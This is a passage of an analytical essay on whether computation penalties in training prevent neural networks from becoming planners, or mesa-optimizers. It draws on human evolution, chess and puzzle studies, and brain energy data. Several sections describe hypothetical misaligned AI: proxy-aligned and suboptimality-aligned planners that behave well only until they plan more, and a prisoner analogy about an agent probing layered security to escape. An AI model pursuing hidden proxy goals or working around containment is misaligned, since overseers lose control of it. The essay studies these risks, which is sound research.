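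Vendrov allows for exceptions. Search is at little disadvantage in randomized mazes, which have few regularities for a heuristic to exploit, so a bias toward simplicity could lead training to favor it. Training might also produce a controller, a system that steers toward a target without evaluating alternatives, as a thermostat does. Vendrov's argument is about the typical case, whereas Hubinger, in the argument about minimal circuits, asked whether a penalty could rule out deception altogether. Vendrov disputes a premise of Hubinger's argument, that search is the most efficient way to do the task.

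In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) replied that heuristics can be general-purpose and that search is recursive. For example, an estimate of how long a journey takes helps with any errand, so a planner can use it for many goals, while a bundle of direct rules needs a rule for each errand. A recursive search breaks a problem into subproblems and runs the same procedure on each. Both features let a planner do more with given resources than Vendrov's account suggests.

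Vendrov and Wentworth also meant different things by search. In the comments on Vendrov's post, Wentworth defined it as any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Enumerating actions and checking their consequences is one such method, and a very wasteful one. Wentworth observed that people working on hard problems mostly think about subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov agreed, and estimated that they directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, which Vendrov called "not very search-like" compared with algorithms that evaluate millions. But comparing a few dozen courses of action is still planning, even if it hardly counts as search by Vendrov's standard. Vendrov's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that networks will search on a huge scale, but it is little evidence about whether they will plan the way people do.

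Another commenter asked what an algorithm as capable as a human would look like if it did no search. Vendrov named AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which probably does not weigh many possibilities before acting. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, runs a tree search over tens of thousands of positions before each move. Vendrov was less sure about AlphaZero's network without the tree search, but guessed that it was not searching either. Jenner and colleagues later found look-ahead in the network of Leela Chess Zero, which learns to play in a similar way. This counts against Vendrov's guess, though representing a move two turns ahead is much less than weighing many alternatives.

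### Pressure for short descriptions

Vendrov's brief remark about humans is more relevant to the human case than the rest of the post. Evolution had to fit its designs through the genomic bottleneck, so it selected for short descriptions as well as efficient computation. Present-day training has no comparable bottleneck, and networks usually have far more parameters than they need. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that pressure for short descriptions favors planners and pressure on running time disfavors them, and our ancestors were under both pressures at once.

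Suppose that a base optimizer adds up a program's running time in steps and α times its length in bits, and prefers the lowest total. A bundle of heuristics is 10,000 bits long and runs for 10 steps. A planner is 1,000 bits long and runs for 5,000 steps. The totals depend on α:

| Weight on length (α) | Heuristics | Planner | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 6,000 | Planner |
| 0.1 | 1,010 | 5,100 | Heuristics |

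The penalty for running time is the same in both rows. Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that this penalty is too weak to prevent planners, but that would be wrong for the second. If the human case is like the first row and neural network training is like the second, humans are a confounded example. They show that cost pressure can fail to prevent planners when there is also strong pressure toward short descriptions.

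Yudkowsky and Soares, prominent defenders of the evolution analogy, accept that natural selection favors simple solutions much more sharply than gradient descent does. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, they put the human genome at about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and observe that gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters on every batch of text. They conclude that AI systems are unlikely to end up with human values. Anyone who uses human evolution to predict that gradient descent will produce planners also has to account for this difference in how strongly the two processes favor simplicity.

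How much this confounds the comparison depends on whether a small genome can encode a large set of heuristics in compressed form. If it can, pressure for brevity did not especially favor planners. Shuvaev and colleagues tested a version of this by training a small "genomic" network of about 2,000 parameters, which takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They used it to generate all of the roughly 600,000 connections in a larger network that recognizes handwritten digits. Before any training of its own, the larger network got 94% of digits right, compared with about 98% for an ordinary network after full training. That is a 322-fold compression of what looks like pure heuristic, with no planning. At 1,038-fold compression, the score was 79%.

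The human genome's compression ratio is about a million, roughly a thousand times more severe than the harshest compression in that experiment, where accuracy was already falling. The compressed digit network also learned pictures of clothing somewhat more slowly than a network starting from scratch. Shuvaev and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of both tasks, and found that compression helped with transfer between harder image datasets. So a bottleneck does not force evolution to build planners, but it probably makes heuristics harder to install as brains grow, and the confounder remains in a weaker form.

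*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks trained through a bottleneck had far more compressible weights than directly trained ones and performed as well on two tasks. Ordinary training therefore missed short solutions that existed, as Vendrov's argument would predict.

A commenter on Vendrov's post thought that gradient descent favors behaviors with short descriptions even without a bottleneck. Training starts from random weights, and simple behaviors probably correspond to many more settings of the weights than complicated ones, so training is more likely to reach a simple behavior. Vendrov agreed that large networks find solutions that generalize, but attributed this to a preference for functions with a small norm (roughly, small in overall size), which need not have short descriptions. As a counterexample, Vendrov gave a model consisting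 of a single square matrix. Almost every random matrix is invertible, and in general no description of what such a matrix does is shorter than the matrix itself. The commenter conceded that they probably disagreed about the link between simplicity and the number of settings, and the exchange ended without resolving it.

### Loops in brains and in transformers

*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* (2025), an unfinished forum post, argues that planning algorithms are easy for evolution to find and hard for gradient descent. These algorithms are usually loops, and a brain can run loops because its neurons fire repeatedly. It can consider ten plans by running each through the same circuit. A single mutation can add a structure that keeps interacting with the rest of the brain for a lifetime. But a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, uses each weight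 at only one stage of a forward pass. If a circuit for judging a plan takes a million weights (an invented figure), ten rounds of judging and revising take ten million, and training has to learn each round separately.

The post also argues that gradient descent should rarely build a structure whose parts are useless until all of them are in place, because it moves each weight in the direction that would help if the others stayed fixed. If so, the argument that training favors search because search is compact fails for transformers, where a loop that takes a few lines in a programming language has to be written out in full.

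The author posted this argument as an unfinished draft because they had found a paper that seemed to refute it. The paper reported that transformers can learn to carry out something like gradient descent within a single pass. In the comments, the author conceded that the main idea was apparently wrong. The author withdrew that concession in a note at the top of the post, arguing that a strange variant of gradient descent in a simplified one-layer transformer, trained on very particular problems, does not show that looping algorithms are easy to find.

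The point about coordination in those comments has a good answer. Self-attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input, is already close to a step of gradient descent, so a layer needs only a modest adjustment to perform one. Each step also reduces the error on its own, so training can reinforce the first before the second has developed. This argument works for optimization that improves an answer a little at a time, but less well for a search that produces nothing useful until its last round.

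Some architectures do reuse their weights. The author exempts recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, and admits to finding them scarier. The network in which Taufeeque and colleagues found a Sokoban planner is recurrent. Transformers also apply the same weights at every position of their input, so they can process many candidates in parallel, but each round that uses the results of the previous one needs another layer.

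The larger gap in the argument is that it leaves out generated text. A language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) per forward pass, then runs again with that token added to its input. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta with 126 layers of about four sequential operations each, can take at most about 500 sequential steps per token. A thousand tokens of written reasoning would allow up to about 500,000 steps, all with the same weights. A commenter raised this, and the author replied that a loop of this kind is different from an optimization algorithm inside one pass. That is true, and it matters to anyone looking for hidden planners, but it doesn't affect whether the whole system plans. A model that writes out several options, works through what each would lead to and picks one is planning, even if the work is spread over many passes.

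The loop argument is therefore better evidence about where a model will plan than about whether it will. Within a single pass, each extra round of search takes more layers and weights, which should keep searches short. Across many passes, the model reuses its weights much as a brain reuses its neurons, so an extra round takes only time and energy. Our ancestors faced a similar trade-off, and a developer who penalizes long reasoning puts the model under roughly the same pressure.

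### Evolution as the designer of a learner

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes the most general case against the comparison. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities outgrow the methods that kept it aligned, much as human abilities outgrew anything evolution had built directly. Pope replies that evolution works on two levels. In each generation, animals learn throughout their lives and then die, and nearly all they learned is lost. Selection then makes one small change to the genes. Assuming two updates a second for 20 years, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates for each evolutionary step. Human abilities grew rapidly when culture let people pass on some of that learning.

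AI developers instead put most of their computation into one large training run that adjusts the final network directly. Some researchers have tried two-level training, but with a far smaller imbalance in computation between the levels. Pope cites a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner learning loop as in its outer loop, and a later study that got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

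Pope concludes from this that if we understand the mechanism behind something that happened in evolution, and AI development lacks that mechanism, then evolution should carry no weight in forecasts about AI, not even as an illustration. Pope's example is a car company whose cars sometimes explode because the "insane space clowns" who run it fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from its record about the risk of their own cars exploding, though they should still worry about fuel tanks.

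The rule is sound, but the question of planning does not clearly meet its first condition. If humans plan because the genome could not hold enough heuristics, then the mechanism is understood and largely absent from neural network training, and the human case no longer counts as evidence. If humans plan because their surroundings kept presenting situations that no stored answer covered, the same thing can happen in training. Nobody has shown which mechanism was mainly responsible, so the rule supports giving the human evidence less weight. The rule does not affect Demski's argument, which does not depend on how people came to exist.

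Researchers disagree about which biological process gradient descent resembles. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that programmers write for a learning algorithm. Answering a question from CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, he describes evolution as mostly designing a within-lifetime learning algorithm, and adds that a rival school, including Steven Pinker, thinks within-lifetime learning matters much less. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, instead compares gradient descent to evolution and human learning to in-context learning, in which a trained model picks things up from its input without any change to its weights. If Buckman is right, language models do have two levels, and Pope's mechanism is partly present. The bottleneck is still missing,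 though, because the full set of weights passes from training to use.

Barnett and colleagues, like Pope, regard human learning as a closer parallel to gradient descent than evolution is, and *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* also notes that human learning and gradient descent both make fine-grained, targeted changes. If they are right, the human case to examine is learning within a lifetime. This learning adjusts the brain's own connections, so it has the direct access to the computation that evolution lacked. The brain also has limited energy and time, and it does amortize planning. A commuter who had to work out the route in the first week soon drives it without thinking. Yet after decades of learning with this direct access and under cost pressure, adults still plan holidays, careers and arguments.

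The critics have two replies. The first is that evolution may have supplied a brain already suited to planning, so human learning did not have to discover it from nothing. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe evolution as optimizing the starting condition of a network that then learns. Gradient descent usually starts from random weights. The second reply is that people have less experience to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of language models training on trillions of examples, while Pope's figure for a person is about a billion updates in 20 years. Habits need repetition, and a person meets many situations only once or twice, so adults may plan because they don't live long enough to store enough answers.

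The second reply is weaker for skills that people practice intensively. A chess master who has played for thirty years recognizes good moves in most positions at a glance but still stops to calculate when the position is unfamiliar.

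## The argument that cost limits planning without removing it

Chess masters who save their calculation for unfamiliar positions are thinking where it is most likely to help. Many cognitive scientists believe that people generally do this. According to their theory, resource rationality, people decide how much to think by weighing better decisions against the time and effort of thinking. On this view, cost pressure kept our ancestors' planning infrequent, shallow and selective but didn't prevent it. A compute penalty might have a similar effect on a neural network, leaving a planner that mostly behaves like a bundle of heuristics.

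A mind that limits planning in this way relies on habit most of the time and plans when habit is likely to be wrong. *Models of morality* (2013) describes habit as relying only on how well an action has turned out before in a similar situation. Someone who has opened many doors by pushing will push the next one too, even if it has to be pulled.

### When another step of thought is worth its cost

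The rule for when to stop thinking comes from AI research, where its name is rational metareasoning. It says that another step of thought is worthwhile if

E[V_after] − V_now > c

V_now is the expected value of the option that currently looks best. V_after is the expected value of whichever option will look best after the step, E is the average over the step's possible results, and c is the step's cost. Thinking can therefore help only if it might change the choice.

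Suppose a driver can take a main road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a back road, which takes either 20 or 36 minutes with equal probability. A driver who doesn't think about it should take the back road, which averages 28 minutes. By thinking about the day and the hour, the driver could work out whether the back road will be fast, and take the main road if it won't be. The average would fall to 25 minutes, so the thinking is worthwhile if it takes less than three minutes.

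There is also a hill road, which takes either 28 or 44 minutes. If the back road turns out to be fast, the hill road can't beat it, and thinking about it is useless. If the back road turns out to be slow, thinking about the hill road cuts the expected journey from 30 minutes to 29. How much the driver should think depends on how long it takes to think through each road:

| Minutes to think through one road | What the driver should think through |
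|---|---|
| 0.5 | The back road, then the hill road if the back road is slow |
| 2 | The back road only |
| 4 | Nothing |

A planner that considers only whether the next step of thinking is worthwhile can stop too early, because two steps may be useful together when neither is useful alone. Fuller versions of the theory treat planning as a series of decisions about what to think about next.

Four minutes of planning isn't worthwhile for this journey, but it can be for others. If every road took ten times as long, thinking about the back road would save 30 minutes on average, so four minutes of thought would be worthwhile. A fixed penalty on each step of thought removes planning from small decisions first. Planning remains in decisions that matter a lot to the planner's own goals, which are the decisions safety researchers worry about most.

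A planner is also harder to exclude if it can choose when to plan. In the earlier example of forks in a path, a fifth of the forks were new, and a correct turn was worth 1. A planner that thought at every fork did better than stored answers only if thinking at a fork cost less than 0.1. A planner that uses stored answers at familiar forks and thinks only at new ones does better than stored answers alone whenever thinking costs less than 0.5. At a cost of 0.3, stored answers average 0.90 per fork, planning everywhere averages 0.70, and combining the two averages 0.94.

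This is probably the best theoretical argument for the middle view, but it has two weaknesses. The example leaves out the computation needed to recognize which forks are new. The mixture's advantage also shrinks as new situations become rarer. If only one fork in a hundred is new, the advantage is 0.002 per fork, and training would put little pressure on the system to develop a planner.

### How people ration planning

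Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, looked for this kind of rationing in about 12.5 million games from the chess site Lichess. For each position, they had the chess program Stockfish choose a move after looking one move ahead and again after a much deeper search. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in winning chances between the two moves. The difference is zero if both searches choose the same move, and large if, for example, the shallow search picks a move that wins a pawn but misses a mating attack.

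In all 11 time settings, players thought longer when the benefit of thinking was larger. When that benefit was 40 percentage points of winning chance rather than zero, the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games. Stronger players adjusted their time somewhat more.

The researchers also used chess clocks to measure the cost of thinking, defined as the fall in a player's chance of winning as time runs down. This cost rises faster the longer a move takes, and is higher when less time is left. A player who weighed it correctly against the benefit of thinking would think longer as the benefit grew, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Real players did the same, but they responded less to the time left on their own clocks than this ideal player would, and were slowest in the middle of their allotted time. Russek and colleagues do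 not claim that players calculate benefits and costs. A simple habit of slowing down when several moves look about equally good could produce much of this behavior.

People also adjust how far ahead they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave people phone puzzles in which they drew a path through a grid to collect every "gem" without passing through any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead to avoid a dead end. The researchers compared each person's path, up to the first time they backtracked, with eight versions of a planning program that differed only in how many gems ahead they planned. At each depth the puzzles required, the version that planned just far enough to solve them matched people best.

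On the hard puzzles, this match is partly guaranteed, because programs that look less far ahead always run into dead ends there, so people who succeed can't resemble them. The easy puzzles are better evidence, because people could have planned further than necessary and mostly didn't. The analysis covers the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 of the 90 puzzles, and they may be more persistent planners than most. Eluchans and colleagues also cite classic studies in which top chess players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, though another study put grandmasters at 13.8.

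*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) found that people planned more deeply with practice at a version of tic-tac-toe in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. If people simply replaced planning with heuristics as they learned, practice should have made their planning shallower. The study fitted each player's moves with a program that searches a tree of possible continuations, scores positions by simple features such as three pieces in a row, ignores unpromising branches, and sometimes overlooks a feature. The program predicted about 41% of moves exactly, and versions without the tree search did worse.

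Over five sessions, the estimated planning depth of 30 learners rose by about a quarter of a move per session, even though they played faster. They overlooked fewer features, but their judgment of how much each feature mattered didn't improve. They gained roughly 90 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, of which the researchers attribute about 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Planning depth also rose among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

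van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice sharpens people's perception of the features that matter, so they can evaluate more positions in the same time and search deeper. In other words, better heuristics made planning cheaper, and people did more of it. Results from players aged 8 to 25 fit this order of development. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* reports that heuristic quality improved rapidly from early to mid-adolescence and that planning depth increased later. But brains also mature over those years, and neither result tells us what decades of practice would do.

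The estimated depth of four to six moves is less certain than the trend. It is higher than players' own accounts suggest, and a version of the program that stops searching when its choice is unlikely to change gives lower estimates. When the researchers gave 30 other players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time planned more deeply but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more features at the longest limit. This result fits poorly with the idea that people think only as much as is useful.

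Some limits on human planning are reflexes that people apply even when this leaves them worse off. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which 46 volunteers used two buttons to move among six boxes on a screen. Each move won or lost points, and the volunteers had to plan sequences of two to eight moves, so there were up to 256 possible sequences. Some moves brought a large loss of 140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the group. In the 140-point group, there was always an equally good sequence that avoided the loss. In the other groups, the best sequence often went through the loss to reach a gain of 140 points.

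A model that looked ahead through every sequence predicted 77% of the volunteers' choices. Models that allowed for limited look-ahead fitted far better than one based on habit alone. The best model, which was also more likely to stop evaluating a sequence after a large loss, predicted 91%. In 40 of 46 cases, people were more likely to stop after a large loss than elsewhere. They took the loss when a large gain followed it in a short sequence, but tended to miss the same opportunity when it came later in a long one.

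Strict resource rationality predicts that people would stop planning at losses less often when stopping lost them more points. Huys and colleagues found no such difference between the groups. They also found that past rewards influenced people's choices independently of planning. One box often led to a large gain. When people had only one move left, they still moved to that box on about 40% of trials, losing 20 points when they could have gained 20 by going elsewhere.

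Reflexes of this kind may be unavoidable in a mind that limits how much it thinks. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues point out in *The roots of rationality* that deciding how much to think itself takes thought, and so does deciding how much to think about that. Some inflexible part of the system has to end the regress, and processes outside the individual decision, such as learning or evolution, may supply that part. Stopping at large losses could be one such part, useful in everyday life because big losses there often signal a bad plan. If so, a planner that develops under cost pressure should have heuristics inside its search as well as alongside it.

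These experiments show how people plan now, but don't prove that cost pressure in evolution made them plan that way. Adults may learn much of how they ration planning, as the difference between strong and weak chess players suggests. Whether evolution or learning is responsible, people still plan under time pressure.

### Whether people count as mesa-optimizers

Someone could accept this evidence and still deny that people are mesa-optimizers, because the 2019 definition requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. People search only some of the time, and it is hard to say what their objective is.

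In an online discussion of the 2019 paper, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that humans don't seem to have one objective that they optimize for. Most people never think about their ultimate goal, and those who do are often unsure what it is. Someone may want a family at first and later decide that public service is more fulfilling. Shah thought that training might produce systems like this, with broad abilities that work in fairly new situations but no clear separation between an objective and the abilities used to pursue it. Shah also suspected that such a system would be more efficient than one that keeps the two separate, mostly because humans and animals don't seem to keep them separate.

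The planning experiments cover only part of this question. In each of them, the researchers or the rules of a game set the objective, such as points, gems or four in a row, and people searched for ways to achieve it. This shows that people can plan toward a goal they learned about minutes earlier, so for a single task, the search is separable from the objective. But the experiments provide little evidence about the goals people pursue in the rest of their lives, which are the ones Shah had in mind.

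The usual reply is that even partial search is enough to make mesa-optimization a concern. One commenter illustrated this with three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol never thinks about it, though she would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour looking for ways out and planning. To a prison architect, Bob is much more like Alice than Carol. Suppose the prison has five layers of security that each work 90% of the time. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail at once, a one in 100,000 chance. Bob will look for a way to make them fail together. He will probably take longer than Alice to find one, but not vastly longer.

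The example supports the claim that a system is worrying if planning toward a misaligned goal explains some significant part of its behavior. This claim is narrower than the 2019 definition. The example assumes that Bob has a stable goal and returns to it every day. A system whose goals shift would be less like Bob, though not necessarily safer. Another participant in the discussion with Shah worried that we couldn't know whether an AI with messy, humanlike goals would keep to its rules. It might change its mind about those too, like a person who reads something on the internet and decides to become more strategic.

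Shah agreed that the risk doesn't depend on the definition, but thought the definition matters for choosing a remedy. If an AI stores its objective in one place, researchers could try to find it in the network's weights and check it. Shah didn't expect this to work for an AI like Bob.

People therefore meet the definition some of the time, when they compare options against a goal they have in mind. This makes them evidence about the danger the definition was meant to capture, but poor evidence that a trained network would have a single hidden objective.

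### How a time penalty changes goals

People also reduce planning effort by choosing goals that are easier to plan for. In *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs* (Binder, Mattar and colleagues, 2025), participants rebuilt towers from virtual blocks, one section at a time. They could plan each section for as long as they liked, but then had only four seconds to place each block. The researchers paired sections of equal size and used a search program to estimate which one would take more computation to plan. People took longer over that section 66% of the time. When they could choose which section to build, their choices were consistent with weighing progress against the effort of planning that section and the effort left for the rest of the tower. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023) reports a similar result from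 a large behavioral experiment.

A base optimizer can make this kind of choice in advance and build the easier goal into the system. Hubinger and colleagues call this proxy alignment, because the system pursues a proxy that is usually correlated with the base objective. The system can use the computation this saves to compare more plans.

An example with invented numbers shows why this makes a time penalty a double-edged sword. Suppose that judging an option by the base objective takes 100 units of computation and judging it by a proxy takes 10. With 1,000 units, a planner can compare 10 options by the base objective or 100 by the proxy. If the options' values follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. But choosing by the proxy achieves only 2.51 times the correlation between the proxy and the base objective.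 The proxy is therefore better if that correlation is above 1.54/2.51, or about 0.61. The threshold falls as the budget shrinks:

| Computation per decision | Options compared by the base objective | Options compared by the proxy | Correlation above which the proxy does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 2 | 20 | 0.30 |

A heavier penalty pushes training toward smaller budgets, so it can favor a proxy that is only loosely related to what the developers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues add that a proxy helps only if this relationship is fairly stable during training, and that complex environments should increase the pressure toward proxies because they offer more computation to save and more proxies to choose from.

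Whether the penalty is still worthwhile depends on how large the two effects are. Suppose that without a penalty, training produces a planner 90% of the time, and 20% of those planners have misaligned goals. If a penalty cuts the chance of a planner to 30% but raises the misaligned share to 60%, the chance of getting a misaligned planner is 18% either way. The 2019 paper argues only for the direction of each effect, and the human case can't show how large they are.

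Human drives do look like what a time penalty would produce. People mostly want things they can recognize quickly, and those wants can misfire when the things no longer help them reproduce. A taste for sugar was useful when sweet food was scarce but now contributes to disease.

But pressure for a short genome would favor the same drives. Hubinger and colleagues note that early humans could not have inferred the existence of DNA from anything they sensed. For them to care about their genes, the genome would have had to encode a model of DNA, while a desire for food takes little space because the senses already supply most of the information. Human goals would therefore probably have been proxies even if thinking had taken no time or energy. Neural networks have no such bottleneck, and the text a language model learns from may describe how developers train such models, so the base objective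 could be much easier for it to represent. Bhui and colleagues list proxy failure, in which a process drifts from a higher-level objective because its proxies are imperfect, as a general principle that applies well beyond evolution. So we can't treat proxy goals as a sign of time pressure in particular.

Anyone who knows some genetics can work out in seconds that having more children would spread their genes, yet few people make that their goal. Natural selection gave people their goals before they could reason this way, and those goals remained after the reasoning became easy. Similarly, if a compute penalty during training leaves a network with a proxy goal, allowing the network more computation later may not correct that goal.

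More computation could make a planner's behavior worse. Hubinger and colleagues describe a planner that initially knows only a simple strategy for its goal, which happens to serve the base objective too, and later finds a more complicated one that does not. They call this suboptimality alignment, because the planner does what its trainers want only as long as its planning falls short. Similarly, for most of history people had no reliable way to have sex without having children, so their desire for sex served evolution's objective. Generations of thought and experiment then produced effective contraception. A network that plans only a little under a compute penalty might likewise behave well because it stops planning before it finds a better way to reach its own goal, and behave differently once a developer gives it more time.

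## What the human brain pays for planning

Both the argument from humans and the middle view assume that cost pressure acted on our ancestors' thinking. That assumption could fail if the pressure was weak or acted on something other than planning. Measurements of the brain's energy use suggest that the pressure was strong but acted almost entirely on having a large brain, since thinking hard uses barely more energy than resting. But planning did take time, which mattered a great deal in some situations and very little in others.

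### Energy use at rest and at work

An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's resting energy, according to Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) in *The metabolic costs of cognition*. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that the brain uses 3–4% of resting energy in most mammals and about 8% in monkeys and apes.

The brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy in children than in adults. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, found that the share peaks in childhood, at about 66% of resting energy and 43% of daily energy needs. The peak comes well after birth, which is when the brain is largest relative to the body. The brain has nearly finished growing by age five, and Simon, in *Inside the very hungry brains of preschoolers*,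 attributes the peak to the extra connections that children maintain while they learn quickly. The pattern is more certain than the exact percentages, because the brain scans came from only 29 children, whom doctors had suspected of having a brain disorder but who turned out to be healthy (Science News, *A hungry brain slurps up a kid's energy*). The researchers combined these scans with the brain sizes and body weights of other children.

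Effortful thought adds little to these amounts. Jamadar and colleagues put the increase at about 5% of the brain's energy use. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025), in *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, report that the few whole-brain studies found anything from no significant change to an increase of about 10%. A 5% increase in the brain's energy use raises the whole body's resting energy use by only about 1%. Reading in a chair uses the same energy as just sitting there, or very slightly more. Chess is the closest of these activities to planning, and laboratory measurements found that professionals did not use significantly more energy during a match than while sitting and resting, despite a popular story that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day at tournaments.

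*An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* (2024) disputes the idea that thinking uses no extra energy. It cites animal studies in which mental tasks lowered glucose in particular brain regions, and human scans that show local rises in activity. Both findings are compatible with a small increase in the brain's total energy use. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka estimate that a task can raise energy use in a region by up to 50%, but other regions often use less at the same time. An ancestor who was short of food would have been affected by the brain's total use.

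The brain seems unable to save much energy by doing less. In hungry mice, neurons in the visual cortex fire as often as before, and save some energy by controlling their resting voltage less strictly. Some of the firing that happens without a stimulus may protect neurons from toxic by-products. Jamadar and colleagues point out that a much quieter brain would also be slow to get started on a task. Even sleep saves little energy, since the brain uses as much in REM sleep as it does awake, and about 85% as much in other sleep (Hagen, Garfield and Lightner, 2025, *Headmen, shamans, and mothers*).

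Comparisons between work and rest may still miss some of the energy used for planning. People who are told to rest let their minds wander, which draws on memory and imagination, and some of them are presumably thinking about what to do tomorrow. But giving up deliberate planning would not save that energy, because the brain would use it for something else.

### A year of planning

The brain uses about 17 watts, according to Jamadar and colleagues, or about 350 kilocalories (the "calories" on food labels) a day and 15 an hour. If an hour of hard thought raises this by 5%, it adds about 0.7 kilocalories. The table compares this with the extra energy that humans' larger brains require. *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism* (Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a brain three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's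 adds 200 to 300 kilocalories a day.

| Use of energy | Kilocalories per year |
|---|---|
| Running an adult brain | 128,000 |
| The part due to the brain's enlargement | 73,000–110,000 |
| Planning for one hour a day, at 5% extra | 270 |
| Planning for one hour a day, at 10% extra | 530 |
| Planning for 16 hours a day, at 5% extra | 4,300 |

Planning for an hour every day adds about 0.2% to the brain's energy use. Over a year, it takes about as much energy as the enlargement takes in a single day. Giving up that hour would have saved an ancestor as much energy as having a brain 3 grams lighter, out of about 1,400 grams, a difference that may have been too small for selection to act on. Some estimates of the brain's total use are higher, such as the 415 kilocalories a day in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, but planning's share stays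 the same because its energy use rises in proportion. Even if planning doubled the brain's energy use while it lasted, which is far beyond any of the whole-brain measurements, an hour a day would add only about 4%.

### A penalty on size

In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) estimated glucose use per neuron in six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that it varied by only 40%. The brain's total use rose in proportion to the number of neurons. Energy pressure on our ancestors therefore worked much like a penalty on the number of neurons, whatever those neurons did. Among the proposals for AI, it resembles a limit on circuit size much more than a speed prior, which penalizes running time. So human planning is good evidence that planners can survive a heavy penalty on size, but much weaker evidence about penalties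 on running time.

A penalty on size also affects heuristics, because habits need neurons and connections that take energy to maintain all day, even if each habit is useful only once a month. Nobody knows whether a general ability to plan takes more tissue in people than the habits it replaces, so we can't assume that energy pressure worked against planning.

The 2019 model of Hubinger and colleagues, with the running cost λ added, can show how the two kinds of penalty differ. In it, a planner that searches with x bits beats pure heuristics by x(1 − λ − a/N), where N is the number of instances and a is the optimization spent in training on each bit of search ability. Now suppose that planning also needs extra tissue with a fixed upkeep F, which the original model does not include. The planner's advantage becomes

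x(1 − λ − a/N) − F

With a = 1,000, N = 10,000 and λ = 0.1, the bracket is 0.8. If the upkeep F is 4, a planner that searches with 3 bits does worse than heuristics by 1.6, and one that searches with 10 bits does better by 4. The break-even point is 5 bits. Upkeep rules out planners that search only a little, but it gives the others no reason to search less, because it stays the same however much they search. A penalty that grows with the amount of search does give them a reason, because it reduces the value of every bit.

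People ration their thinking, as the studies of chess players and puzzle solvers found. If the energy needed to maintain the brain were the only limit on planning, we would expect people either not to plan or to plan as much as their brains allow. Something other than energy probably limits their thinking.

### The time that thinking takes

An animal that stops to think may miss food, lose a mate or fail to notice a predator. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka list these risks separately from energy use, and accept that they could be a large disadvantage of cognition. Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, describe a related proposal that the feeling of mental fatigue is a signal to switch to something more worthwhile, because concentrating on one task keeps the same mental resources from being used for others.

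An older theory held that hard thinking tires people because it uses up glucose. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that other researchers could not replicate the finding that glucose restores mental performance. *The Central Governor Model of Exercise Regulation Teaches Us Precious Little* (2016) cites an estimate that an effortful task uses at most 0.2 extra calories, which the brain has readily available. Long mental effort also leads to a buildup of glutamate, a signaling molecule, in the prefrontal cortex, and people may tire because the brain has trouble keeping it below toxic levels. That would limit how long people can think even when they have plenty of food and nothing else to do. Otto (2026) notes that neuroscientists still don't agree on why mental effort feels costly.

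The time spent planning can matter far more than the energy it uses. Suppose a forager gathers 500 kilocalories of food an hour (an invented figure). A minute spent thinking instead of gathering loses about 8 kilocalories of food, while the thinking uses about 0.01 kilocalories more than resting would. The loss in food is nearly 700 times the extra energy used. If the forager is stalking an animal that is about to run, a few seconds of thought could lose the whole meal.

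Someone who spends the same minute thinking after dark, or on a long walk home, gives up almost nothing. Hagen and colleagues note that human foragers obtain food much faster than great apes do, which leaves them more time for other activities. So in the rule for when to stop thinking, the cost c varied for our ancestors from almost nothing to too high to justify thinking. Such variation favors a mind that can plan and can also recognize when planning isn't worthwhile.

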